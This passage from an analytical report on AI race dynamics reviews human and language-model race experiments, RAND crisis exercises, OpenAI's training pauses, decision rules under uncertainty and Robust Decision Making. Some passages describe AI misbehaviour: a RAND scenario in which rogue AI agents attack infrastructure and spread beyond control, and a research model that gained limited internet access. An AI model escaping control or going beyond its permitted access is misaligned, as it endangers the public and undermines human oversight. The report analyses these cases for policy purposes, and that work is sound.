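No two governments have yet been in a race to AGI like those in the models, so the evidence on how real players behave is indirect. It comes from volunteers playing for small sums, language models playing the same games, officials taking part in crisis simulations, and the conduct of AI companies so far.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled in 2019. Each player ran a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced their company 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced it 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent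 chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner of a race could lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of this loss was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk set by the experimenters. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had made three unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. The loser of the race ran no such risk. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, split between maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

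The predictions come from an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predicted rates of unsafe moves. The observed rates exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | Expected units each if both are always safe | Expected units each if both are always unsafe | Predicted unsafe moves | Observed unsafe moves |
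|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts a collapse in unsafe play between 60 and 90 percent, but the players' behaviour did not change. The error at 60 percent is understandable, because opening with an unsafe move against a player who starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move gains less than 3 units, or about 5 pence, which few people would notice. The error at 90 percent is more serious, because players made unsafe moves more than half the time even though two players who always did so could expect to lose nearly everything.

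Fernández Domingos and Han registered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent in advance. They added the 10 percent group after the first results departed from the model. That group's higher rate of unsafe play is consistent with the idea that danger encourages restraint, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players analysed at 10 percent and 24 of the 105 at 60 percent. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in a regression that allows for nationality, other traits and the influence of paired players on each other.

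Players' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a very risky bet. This pick was almost unrelated to how often the player later made unsafe moves.

Players seemed to respond to each other. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Part of this association may only reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, the association became less than half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

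The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being further behind was to lower those odds. Fernández Domingos and Han say they looked for these patterns only after their registered hypotheses had failed.

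In the repeated game described earlier, Abraham and colleagues' agreement relies on the threat of racing forever after one violation. People who only become more likely to copy a violation punish it less severely, so a cheat would have less to fear from them than in that model.

The experiment also differs from most of the race models in that a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would deter anyone from taking risks.

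### Language models in the same games

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Human players' share was 56 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 percent, but its moves were hard to predict from anything in the game, while human choices were linked mainly to the opponent's last move.

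Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with the level of risk. It almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost always played safe when it was 90 percent. Its average unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it also played safe nearly always at 60 percent, where the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play. At that level, two safe players earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones, so Opus 5 did well by departing from the prediction.

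The wording of the instructions could matter more than the rules. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would affect the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model has followed the race.

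*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-round scenarios. GPT-5.1, one of the 15, wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. Overall, the models reached the result with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time.

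| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 490 | 317 | 379 |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

*Share of scenarios with the best combined result, which usually meant that both sides cooperated.*

On average, cooperation rates across the games followed the order game theory would suggest. Cooperation was least common in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by defecting, and most common in chicken, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Individual models often departed from this order. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, although cooperation is the best reply to a cooperative partner only in the stag hunt.

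When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium about 91 percent of the time. The models can evidently find the equilibrium, but a story about weapons or elections leads many of them to respond to other factors.

Experiments with language models are not good evidence about how governments behave. A language model has no voters, army or territory to lose, and its choices partly reflect how its developer trained it. If the same payoffs produce 2 percent cooperation in one company's model and 98 percent in another's, an average over models depends mostly on which ones the researchers included. Governments also make decisions through arguments between people with different interests, which a single prompt does not reproduce.

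The models' choices matter in their own right if officials ask such systems for advice or let them negotiate. In the autonomous weapons scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, so a minister's choice of software could affect the advice. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken lowered the rate of best combined results by about 11 percentage points, so attaching a payoff table to a briefing may also make the advice more aggressive.

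Agreements between such systems could also go wrong. Cobben and colleagues described various institutions to six of the models. A trusted mediator, who privately recommends a move to each side, raised the rate of best combined results by 31 percentage points. But binding contracts raised mutual crashes in the game of chicken from 6 to 38 percent, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight. These models are now a generation or more old, so the exact rates are out of date. Anyone planning to use a newer model in a crisis would need to test it with the prompts its users would write.

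### Officials rehearsing a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put officials and experts in the role of the decision-makers that the models describe. Girven reports that RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council for two hours, advising the president on a crisis that changes halfway through.

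*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such sessions. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

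The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In all four sessions, players wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

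The race models have a gap because they usually assume that everyone can tell a rival's move from an accident. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, a country that mistakes a rogue AI for a Chinese attack might retaliate against a partner that has kept its promises.

Another RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), is closer to a race. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already reached it. Over six sessions, players who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. These beliefs correspond to the two sides of the RAND formula, the gain from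 speed and the shared harm.

The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the beliefs caused the advice. Someone who already favours confronting China may find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. RAND could test whether the beliefs affect the advice by telling randomly chosen groups that the lead would last two months and the rest that it would last ten years. That would take more sessions than either scenario had, but *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions on a single scenario, with 119 participants.

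Nobody in the Robot Insurgency sessions played China, so the players never saw a rival respond. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game that researchers have run since 2018, opposing teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues questioned the three people who had led 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024, and reported the lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

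The facilitators said companies generally ended up racing, and often told governments that safety came first while neglecting it internally. Teams stole each other's AI models and research in most games. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, governments usually had to impose them, and deception was common even then. Rival blocs often formed along national lines, with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

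That last pattern suggests that a losing state might well be willing to attack, as MAIM requires. But deterrence has failed if the attack takes place, and in these games the threat often did not stop the leader from continuing.

The game has a race built into it, though, and one of its stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also relied on facilitators' memories instead of counting what happened in each game. A race in most of the 43 games is therefore weak evidence of how likely one is in reality.

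A role-play without controls is better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it would. A single session can reveal that a plan depends on knowing who launched an attack, or that nobody has a list of systems to shut down. Players may also make moves that a modeller left out, such as theft or asking a rival for help. To learn whether inspections or a hotline would change the outcome, the organisers would have to run otherwise similar games with and without them.

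### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work while its rivals carried on. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

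These pauses refute the claim that no company will ever stop unless the others do. They are less clear evidence against the prisoner's dilemma model, in which a company should keep racing whatever its rivals do, because an incident changes several things at once. It may raise the company's estimate of the danger, expose it to lawsuits and regulation, and reveal a fault that would ruin later training, which the company would have to fix to stay in the race.

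The pauses were also short. In Gan's example of a pause agreement, the leader is six months ahead, and an 11-day pause would use up about 6 percent of that lead. A company might accept this even if it would never accept a delay long enough to lose first place.

OpenAI stopped training but resumed within two weeks, and models that disagree can all explain this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may pause when its AI gets ahead of safety, which fits OpenAI's decision to stop. Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race unless governments change the payoffs, which fits the quick restart. The rivals' behaviour does not show which model is better either, because a short pause gives them little reason to slow down even if they would join a lasting one.

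A better test would compare companies that had similar incidents, some with a rival close behind and some with a large lead. If pressure from rivals matters as it does in the models, the companies with close rivals should pause less often or for a shorter time. Researchers would need to know about incidents that didn't lead to a pause, and companies have less reason to publicise those.

### Which assumptions hold up

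The best-supported assumption is that players react to what they think a rival is doing. The laboratory race supports it, though not conclusively, and so do the exercises. The RAND formula also assumes that the expected prize for coming first encourages racing and that greater danger discourages it. The exercises are consistent with the first of these assumptions, but support for the second is weaker. Officials who worried about safety did recommend more restraint, but laboratory players hardly responded when their own risk rose from 60 to 90 percent.

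The results are evidence against sharp thresholds. In the RAND example, countries must race if the shared harm is 15 and can restrain themselves if it is 17. Real people are unlikely to switch so neatly, and the laboratory players did not switch even when the stakes changed far more. Such a threshold is safer for identifying which changes would make restraint easier than for predicting what a particular government will do. The experiment did not measure how many steps ahead people think, so it did not test level-k reasoning in AI races.

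The largest gap in the human evidence is that no study isolates how players weigh a harm that would fall on everyone. Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on this. A small change to the laboratory race could test it. A setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and the experimenters would vary whether a second unsafe player makes the setback more likely. Volunteers playing for £2 would still be a poor stand-in for a government facing ruin, but the experiment would test the assumption on which the models disagree most.

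## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

A government deciding how fast to develop AI may not know how dangerous the technology is, or whether slowing down would lead its rival to slow down too. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, and governments with the same information may choose different policies depending on which rule they use.

In the following invented example, a government can race, pace regardless of what its rival does, or pace only if inspectors can verify that the rival is pacing too. Each number is the utility of a policy in one possible future.

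| | Low hazard | High hazard, rival reciprocates | High hazard, rival does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Pace alone | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| Pace if verified | 65 | 55 | 12 |

### Four rules

Let u(d, s) be the payoff of policy d in future s, and p(s) the probability of that future.

- Expected value: choose the policy with the highest Σₛ p(s) u(d, s).
- Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950: choose the policy with the highest minₛ u(d, s), its worst payoff.
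- Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951: choose the policy with the lowest maxₛ [u*(s) − u(d, s)], where u*(s) is the best payoff that any available policy gets in future s.
- Maxmin expected utility: choose the policy with the highest min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) u(d, s), where C is the uncertainty set.

Suppose the government gives the three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For the last rule, suppose instead it knows only that the probability of low hazard is between 0.2 and 0.6, and it splits the remainder equally between the other two futures.

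| | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Lowest expected value over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 54 | 10 | 40 | 28 |
| Pace alone | 39 | 15 | 40 | 38 |
| Pace if verified | 52.4 | 12 | 15 | 39.8 |

Race has the highest expected value, and Pace alone has the best worst-case outcome, which makes it the maximin choice. Pace if verified is the minimax regret choice because it falls short of the best policy in each of the three futures by only 15, 5 and 3. Race falls 40 short if the rival would have reciprocated, and Pace alone falls 40 short if the hazard is low. Pace if verified is also the best policy under maxmin expected utility.

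Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed the last rule to explain a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a drawn ball don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because if black is less likely than one half in the second urn, red must be more likely. Suppose instead that a person thinks the share of black balls could be anything from 30 to 70 percent and judges each bet by its worst case. Either bet on the second urn is then worth $30, while a bet on the first is worth $50.

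This rule is more cautious when the uncertainty set is larger. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains, in terms of costs, that the rule gives the same answer as expected value if the set contains a single probability for each future, and the same answer as maximin if it contains every possible combination of probabilities. In the AI example, Pace alone would win if the government thought the probability of low hazard might be below about 0.14.

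### How much the government needs to know

Some of these choices do not depend on the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates options that have the higher expected utility under every probability in the set from options that are better only in a worst-case comparison. Pace if verified beats Pace alone at every probability of low hazard from 0.2 to 0.6, so a government that accepts this range can rule out Pace alone, however cautious it is.

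That leaves Race, which has a higher expected value than Pace if verified only if the probability of low hazard is above 0.55. The government's advisers therefore only need to agree on whether the probability is above 0.55. If they can't, it may help to compare how large each mistake could be. Within the range, Pace if verified is never more than 1.6 behind Race, while Race can be 11.8 behind Pace if verified.

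### A rejected option that changes the choice

Minimax regret has a serious flaw, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose an official proposes a fourth policy, a crash programme of defences against a hostile rival, which pays 0, 0 and 60. None of the four rules picks it. But it raises the best available payoff in the last future from 15 to 60, so every other policy's regret there goes up by 45:

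| | Low hazard | High hazard, rival reciprocates | High hazard, rival does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Pace alone | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Pace if verified | 15 | 5 | 48 | 48 |
| Crash programme | 80 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

The choice changes from Pace if verified to Pace alone. The government may have learned from the crash programme that it could do a lot about a hostile rival, but Pace alone is still an odd response, because it gains 3 against that rival and gives up 25 if the hazard is low.

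A supporter of racing could do the same by proposing a reckless sprint that yields 130 if the hazard is low and nothing otherwise. Adding this option to the original three policies makes Race the choice, with a largest regret of 50. Anderson and Zachary prove that, in general, any option that is the sole best in at least one future can be made the choice by adding another option. They worry that when planners choose among projects from competing firms, a firm could propose a project just to help another project win. In one of their examples, a planner approves project X only if nobody has proposed project Z, even though the planner would reject Z.

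They also show that a rule based on ordinary regrets can avoid the problem only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. People usually use regret to avoid relying on such probabilities. A partial remedy is to compare each policy with the median payoff in each future instead of the best payoff, because a single extreme proposal cannot move the median far. In the AI example, this rule selects Pace if verified with or without the crash programme. Officials who prefer ordinary regret can at least repeat the calculation, leaving out each rejected option in turn, to see whether the answer changes.

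### Which futures belong in the table

Maximin does not depend on rejected options, but it can depend entirely on one unlikely future. Suppose the government adds a future in which disaster strikes whatever anyone does, and Race yields 2 while both kinds of pacing yield 1. Maximin now selects Race because of that 1-unit difference, however unlikely the future is. The addition barely affects minimax regret, since no policy's regret in that future exceeds 1.

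Maximin can also make evidence useless. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows people's welfare under the current policy, but has only a vote showing how many would do better under a new one. Suppose average welfare is now 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maximin keeps the current policy even if 99 percent vote for the change, because the winners might gain almost nothing and the losers might lose everything. Minimax regret adopts the change if more than 40 percent prefer it.

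Worst-case reasoning can support racing as well as caution, because domination by a hostile rival may also be a worst case. People often associate worst-case reasoning with caution about technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, uses legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of the danger. In the AI example, however, Race would be the maximin choice if both kinds of pacing had payoffs below 10 against a rival that did not reciprocate.

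Minimax regret is also sensitive to the list of futures. If the government's hawks persuade it that the rival will never reciprocate, and it deletes the middle column, Race's largest regret falls to 5 and Race becomes the choice. If its doves persuade it that low hazard is impossible, it chooses Pace, the only policy with no regret in any remaining future. Whoever draws up the list can therefore get any of the three policies chosen without assigning a probability to any future.

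Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme ones alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting it. Two scenarios are always enough to determine the answer when a planner chooses one quantity and each scenario's regret curve has a single low point. The operator tested its choice of scenarios thoroughly in 2017 and its recommendation held up, but in 2021 a panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

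Anderson and Zachary suggest ranking the scenarios by likelihood without giving them exact probabilities. A planner might say only that an extreme scenario is no more likely than the ordinary one it came from, and then apply the worst-case rule to all the probabilities that fit that ranking. If the government in the AI example accepts that low hazard is at least as likely as either of the other futures, Pace if verified has the best worst case, at 38.5, compared with 36.7 for Race and 27.5 for Pace alone. Officials may agree on such a ranking much more easily than on a set of numbers.

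In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) object that decision theory offers no guidance on which futures to include. They give each future a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than simply including or excluding it. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one, so a decision-maker can take one future more seriously without taking another less seriously.

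With minimax regret, the decision-maker can multiply each regret by the degree of membership of the future in which it occurs. If the other two futures have full membership, the choice switches from "Pace if verified" to "Race" once the membership of the reciprocating-rival future falls below 0.375. Hawks and doves can then debate that future's degree of membership instead of whether to delete its column from the table.

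The same approach often fails with maximin, as Dominitz and Manski show, because multiplying a payoff by a small number makes it look like a bad outcome. If low hazard has a membership of 0.1 and the other futures have 1, the payoffs in the first column shrink to 8, 4 and 6.5. Maximin then picks Race because the government has almost ruled out the future that favors racing.

All of this concerns what *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls "known unknowns". To account for futures that nobody has thought of, Dominitz and Manski propose setting limits on how good or bad each policy's result could be. That is an honest approach, but with AI the limits might be so wide that they rule out very little.

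### Should a government always name a probability?

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) disputes the Bayesian view, taken from Savage, that a government should always settle on probabilities. In its example, an American administration is considering war against a country suspected of building nuclear weapons, but its experts cannot agree on how likely the country is to have a working weapon within a year. If a probability of 90 percent would justify war and 20 percent would not, the paper argues, it is not rational to pick 90 percent arbitrarily and act as if it were known. The administration could reasonably keep the peace unless there is good evidence for war, or compare worst cases.

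Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, similarly criticizes policy research for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. Manski blames a scientific community that rewards strong findings and a public that wants simple answers. Experts who put the chance of an AI disaster at exactly one in 10 or one in 10,000 are open to the same criticism.

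Gilboa and colleagues admit that worst-case rules break one of Savage's consistency rules, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same in some event, changing that shared payment should not change which bet is better. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red wins one time in three, but a bet on blue may never win, so red has the better worst case. If both bets also win on yellow, the bet on blue wins two times in three, but the bet on red may still win only one time in three, so blue now has the better worst case.

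*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues that anyone who accepts such choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. For example, suppose a bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and a ball from Ellsberg's second urn is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is red. Whatever is in the urn, the bet wins half the time, so it is worth $50. Once the coin has landed, the bet depends on one colour, and its worst-case value is $30 whichever side came up. Someone who follows the worst-case rule at each stage would refuse to sell the bet for $40 before the toss but agree to afterwards, and might therefore prefer not to see the coin. A government with this attitude could turn down free intelligence about its rival.

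This is a strong objection to using a worst-case rule mechanically, but a government would still need a source for its probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not determine what makes a belief reasonable.

Bayesians and supporters of the worst-case rule may also disagree less about policy than about principle. A Bayesian who thinks every probability of low hazard from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally plausible would use the average, 0.4. Pace if verified then has an expected value of 46.1 and Race has 41, so the Bayesian chooses Pace if verified, which is also the choice under the worst-case rule. The two approaches give different answers if the Bayesian insists on 0.6, and it is then fair to ask what evidence supports that figure.

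### What minimax regret has recommended on climate

Minimax regret is the mainstream criterion in the theory of policy choice, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026). Climate researchers have applied it in detail to a problem that, like AI risk, involves long horizons, disputed models and possible catastrophe.

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) combines six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year. A discount rate measures how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about what people today owe to later generations. DeCanio and colleagues worked out the best path for cutting emissions under each of the 42 combinations, then calculated how far each path,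 and a policy of doing nothing, would fall short if a different combination were correct.

They repeated this for nine sets of assumptions about the costs of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Each time, the minimax regret choice was a path designed for a discount rate of 2 percent. Under seven of the nine sets, that path kept peak warming below 2°C even in the most sensitive climate model.

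The low rate comes out best because the possible mistakes are so unequal. In one of the climate models, doing nothing costs 0.79 percent of the discounted value of future world output at a 5 percent rate, and the best policy costs 0.51 percent. At a 1 percent rate, the figures are 42 and 3.5 percent. Someone who chooses inaction has little to regret if 5 percent is right and a great deal if 1 percent is. The result also depends on which rates DeCanio and colleagues included. If their range had started at 3 percent, none of the candidate paths would have used a 2 percent rate.

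DeCanio and colleagues think regret could help people with different values to agree, because each can see how far a policy falls short by their own standards. This is appealing for AI, where officials disagree about values as well as facts. But the people with the most to lose have the greatest influence on a minimax regret decision, and others may not accept that as a compromise.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used a wider range of models. They combined different accounts of population and growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. Minimax regret chose a policy that ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Peak warming under it averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C,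 whereas some of the other policies led to 5°C. (These figures are themselves averages within each model, so the actual warming could be higher.)

Here too, one kind of mistake was much worse than the other. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists still disagree about whether it does.

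Rennels and colleagues also calculated the best policy for someone who gives all 100 models equal probability. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to aversion to regret. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because the policy with the lowest average regret also reached zero emissions in 2050. Minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, so this policy and the equal-probability one have the same objective. They differ because the equal-probability policy could follow any path, while the other had to be one of 100 candidates. That restriction may therefore explain at least part of the thirty-year difference.

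Both studies also fix each policy at the start, so nobody can change it after learning more. Rennels and colleagues say their models could cover climate tipping points better, which might matter a lot. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) reports that including five interacting tipping points raised one estimate of the initial social cost of carbon (the harm done by an extra tonne of emissions) nearly eightfold.

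AI policy is also harder because rivals react, which these climate studies leave out. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Race has an expected value of 54 and Pace if verified has 52.4. But suppose that offering verified pacing makes the rival more willing to reciprocate, moving 0.04 of probability from the last future to the middle one. Pace if verified then rises to 54.1, making it the better choice even by expected value.

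## Testing policies across many possible futures

The AI example in the previous section had only three futures, and deleting one could change the choice. RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM) generates hundreds or thousands of futures, so the result depends less on any single one. It can also test policies that change as events unfold, which the climate studies did not do.

### How the procedure works

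Lempert and colleagues describe RDM as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start from a policy, often the current one, and look for the futures in which it would fail. The steps are:

1. Officials and other interested groups list the policies, the uncertain factors and the measures of success. Analysts supply one or more computer models that calculate how a policy would turn out under given assumptions.
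2. The computer runs every policy in many futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. Statistical software looks for the conditions that separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. The participants revise the policy to deal with those conditions. They may add signposts, which are observable events or trends that trigger a planned change of course. Then they test the new version and weigh the improvement against its cost.

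Analysts repeat the cycle until they settle on a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures even if it is best in few of them. There is no standard formula for acceptable performance; analysts sometimes use minimax regret, but more often they count the futures in which a policy meets a target.

Scenario discovery usually produces a "box", a short list of conditions such as "rainfall drops by at least 10 percent and imported water becomes expensive". Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, gives three measures of a good box. Two of them are fractions, in which the futures "of interest" are those the analysts want to explain, such as a policy's failures:

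coverage = futures of interest inside the box / all futures of interest

density = futures of interest inside the box / all futures inside the box

The third measure, interpretability, is the number of factors the box restricts. Fewer is better because people have to understand and discuss the box.

A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly shaves off a thin slice, trying to raise the density, which tends to lower the coverage. In an example from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, 89 of 882 futures are of interest. The algorithm ends with a box of 45 futures, all of them of interest, so the density is 100 percent and the coverage is 45/89, or 51 percent. But the box restricts six factors, which is a lot to explain.

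### A water plan and an insurance law

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, drew up a 25-year plan to use 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later RAND helped the agency test it against 200 possible futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water, people's use of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its targets. The plan counted as failing in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

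The water agency's plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures tested. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of precipitation reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected water imports more than expected. The managers could therefore ask what would protect the agency if all three happened, without having to agree on a climate forecast.

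One answer was to keep the plan's early steps but compare projected supply and demand every five years, and take corrective action whenever the gap passed a set threshold. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage of surplus water for dry years cut them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Making every improvement on the list at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

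Most of the gain came from the updates every five years, and the simulation assumed that managers would notice the gap and act. If they did not, the agency would be left with the 2005 plan.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance is closer to strategic AI risk because it involved people's behaviour. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses, and in 2007 it was debating whether to continue. RAND ran a model thousands of times, varying 17 factors, to see when the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The two factors that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover.

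The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, and almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues, who helped develop RDM, say the study contributed significantly to the debate.

### Sampling the race game

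The two-country RAND race game is simple enough to show the method on a small scale. The policy is an agreement in which both countries hold back. It can hold if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

that is, if the gain from speed is less than the shared harm from racing. Suppose the countries know only rough limits for each quantity. A computer draws x from 0 to 0.5, A − B from 0 to 100 and c from 0 to 20, independently and with every value in a range equally likely. Restraint can hold in about 48 percent of the resulting futures. Here are four possible boxes, with the futures in which restraint can hold as those of interest:

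| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A − B below 50 | 69% | 71% |
| c above 10 | 66% | 68% |
| A − B below 50 and c above 10 | 90% | 46% |
| A − B below 20 and c above 10 | 100% | 21% |

Restraint can hold in nine out of ten futures in the third box, but more than half of all the futures where it can hold lie outside the box. A diplomat who negotiated only when a case fell inside this box would rarely waste time on a hopeless case but would pass up many promising ones.

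These shares describe the sample and are not forecasts. Restraint could hold in 69 percent of futures if the computer drew c from 0 to 40 instead, or in 31 percent if it drew A − B from 0 to 200 and kept the original range for c. Neither change would reflect new knowledge about AI. But the 100 percent in the last row follows from the formula and does not depend on the ranges the analysts choose. When A − B is below 20, the gain from speed cannot exceed 0.5 × 20 = 10, so any c above 10 is enough.

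Analysts next revise the policy. Suppose the countries also agree that the winner will share enough of the technology to halve A − B. Restraint can then hold in 69 percent of the original futures instead of 48 percent. This comparison is more reliable than either percentage, because halving A − B lowers the gain from speed in every future. The comparison assumes that the winner would keep the promise.

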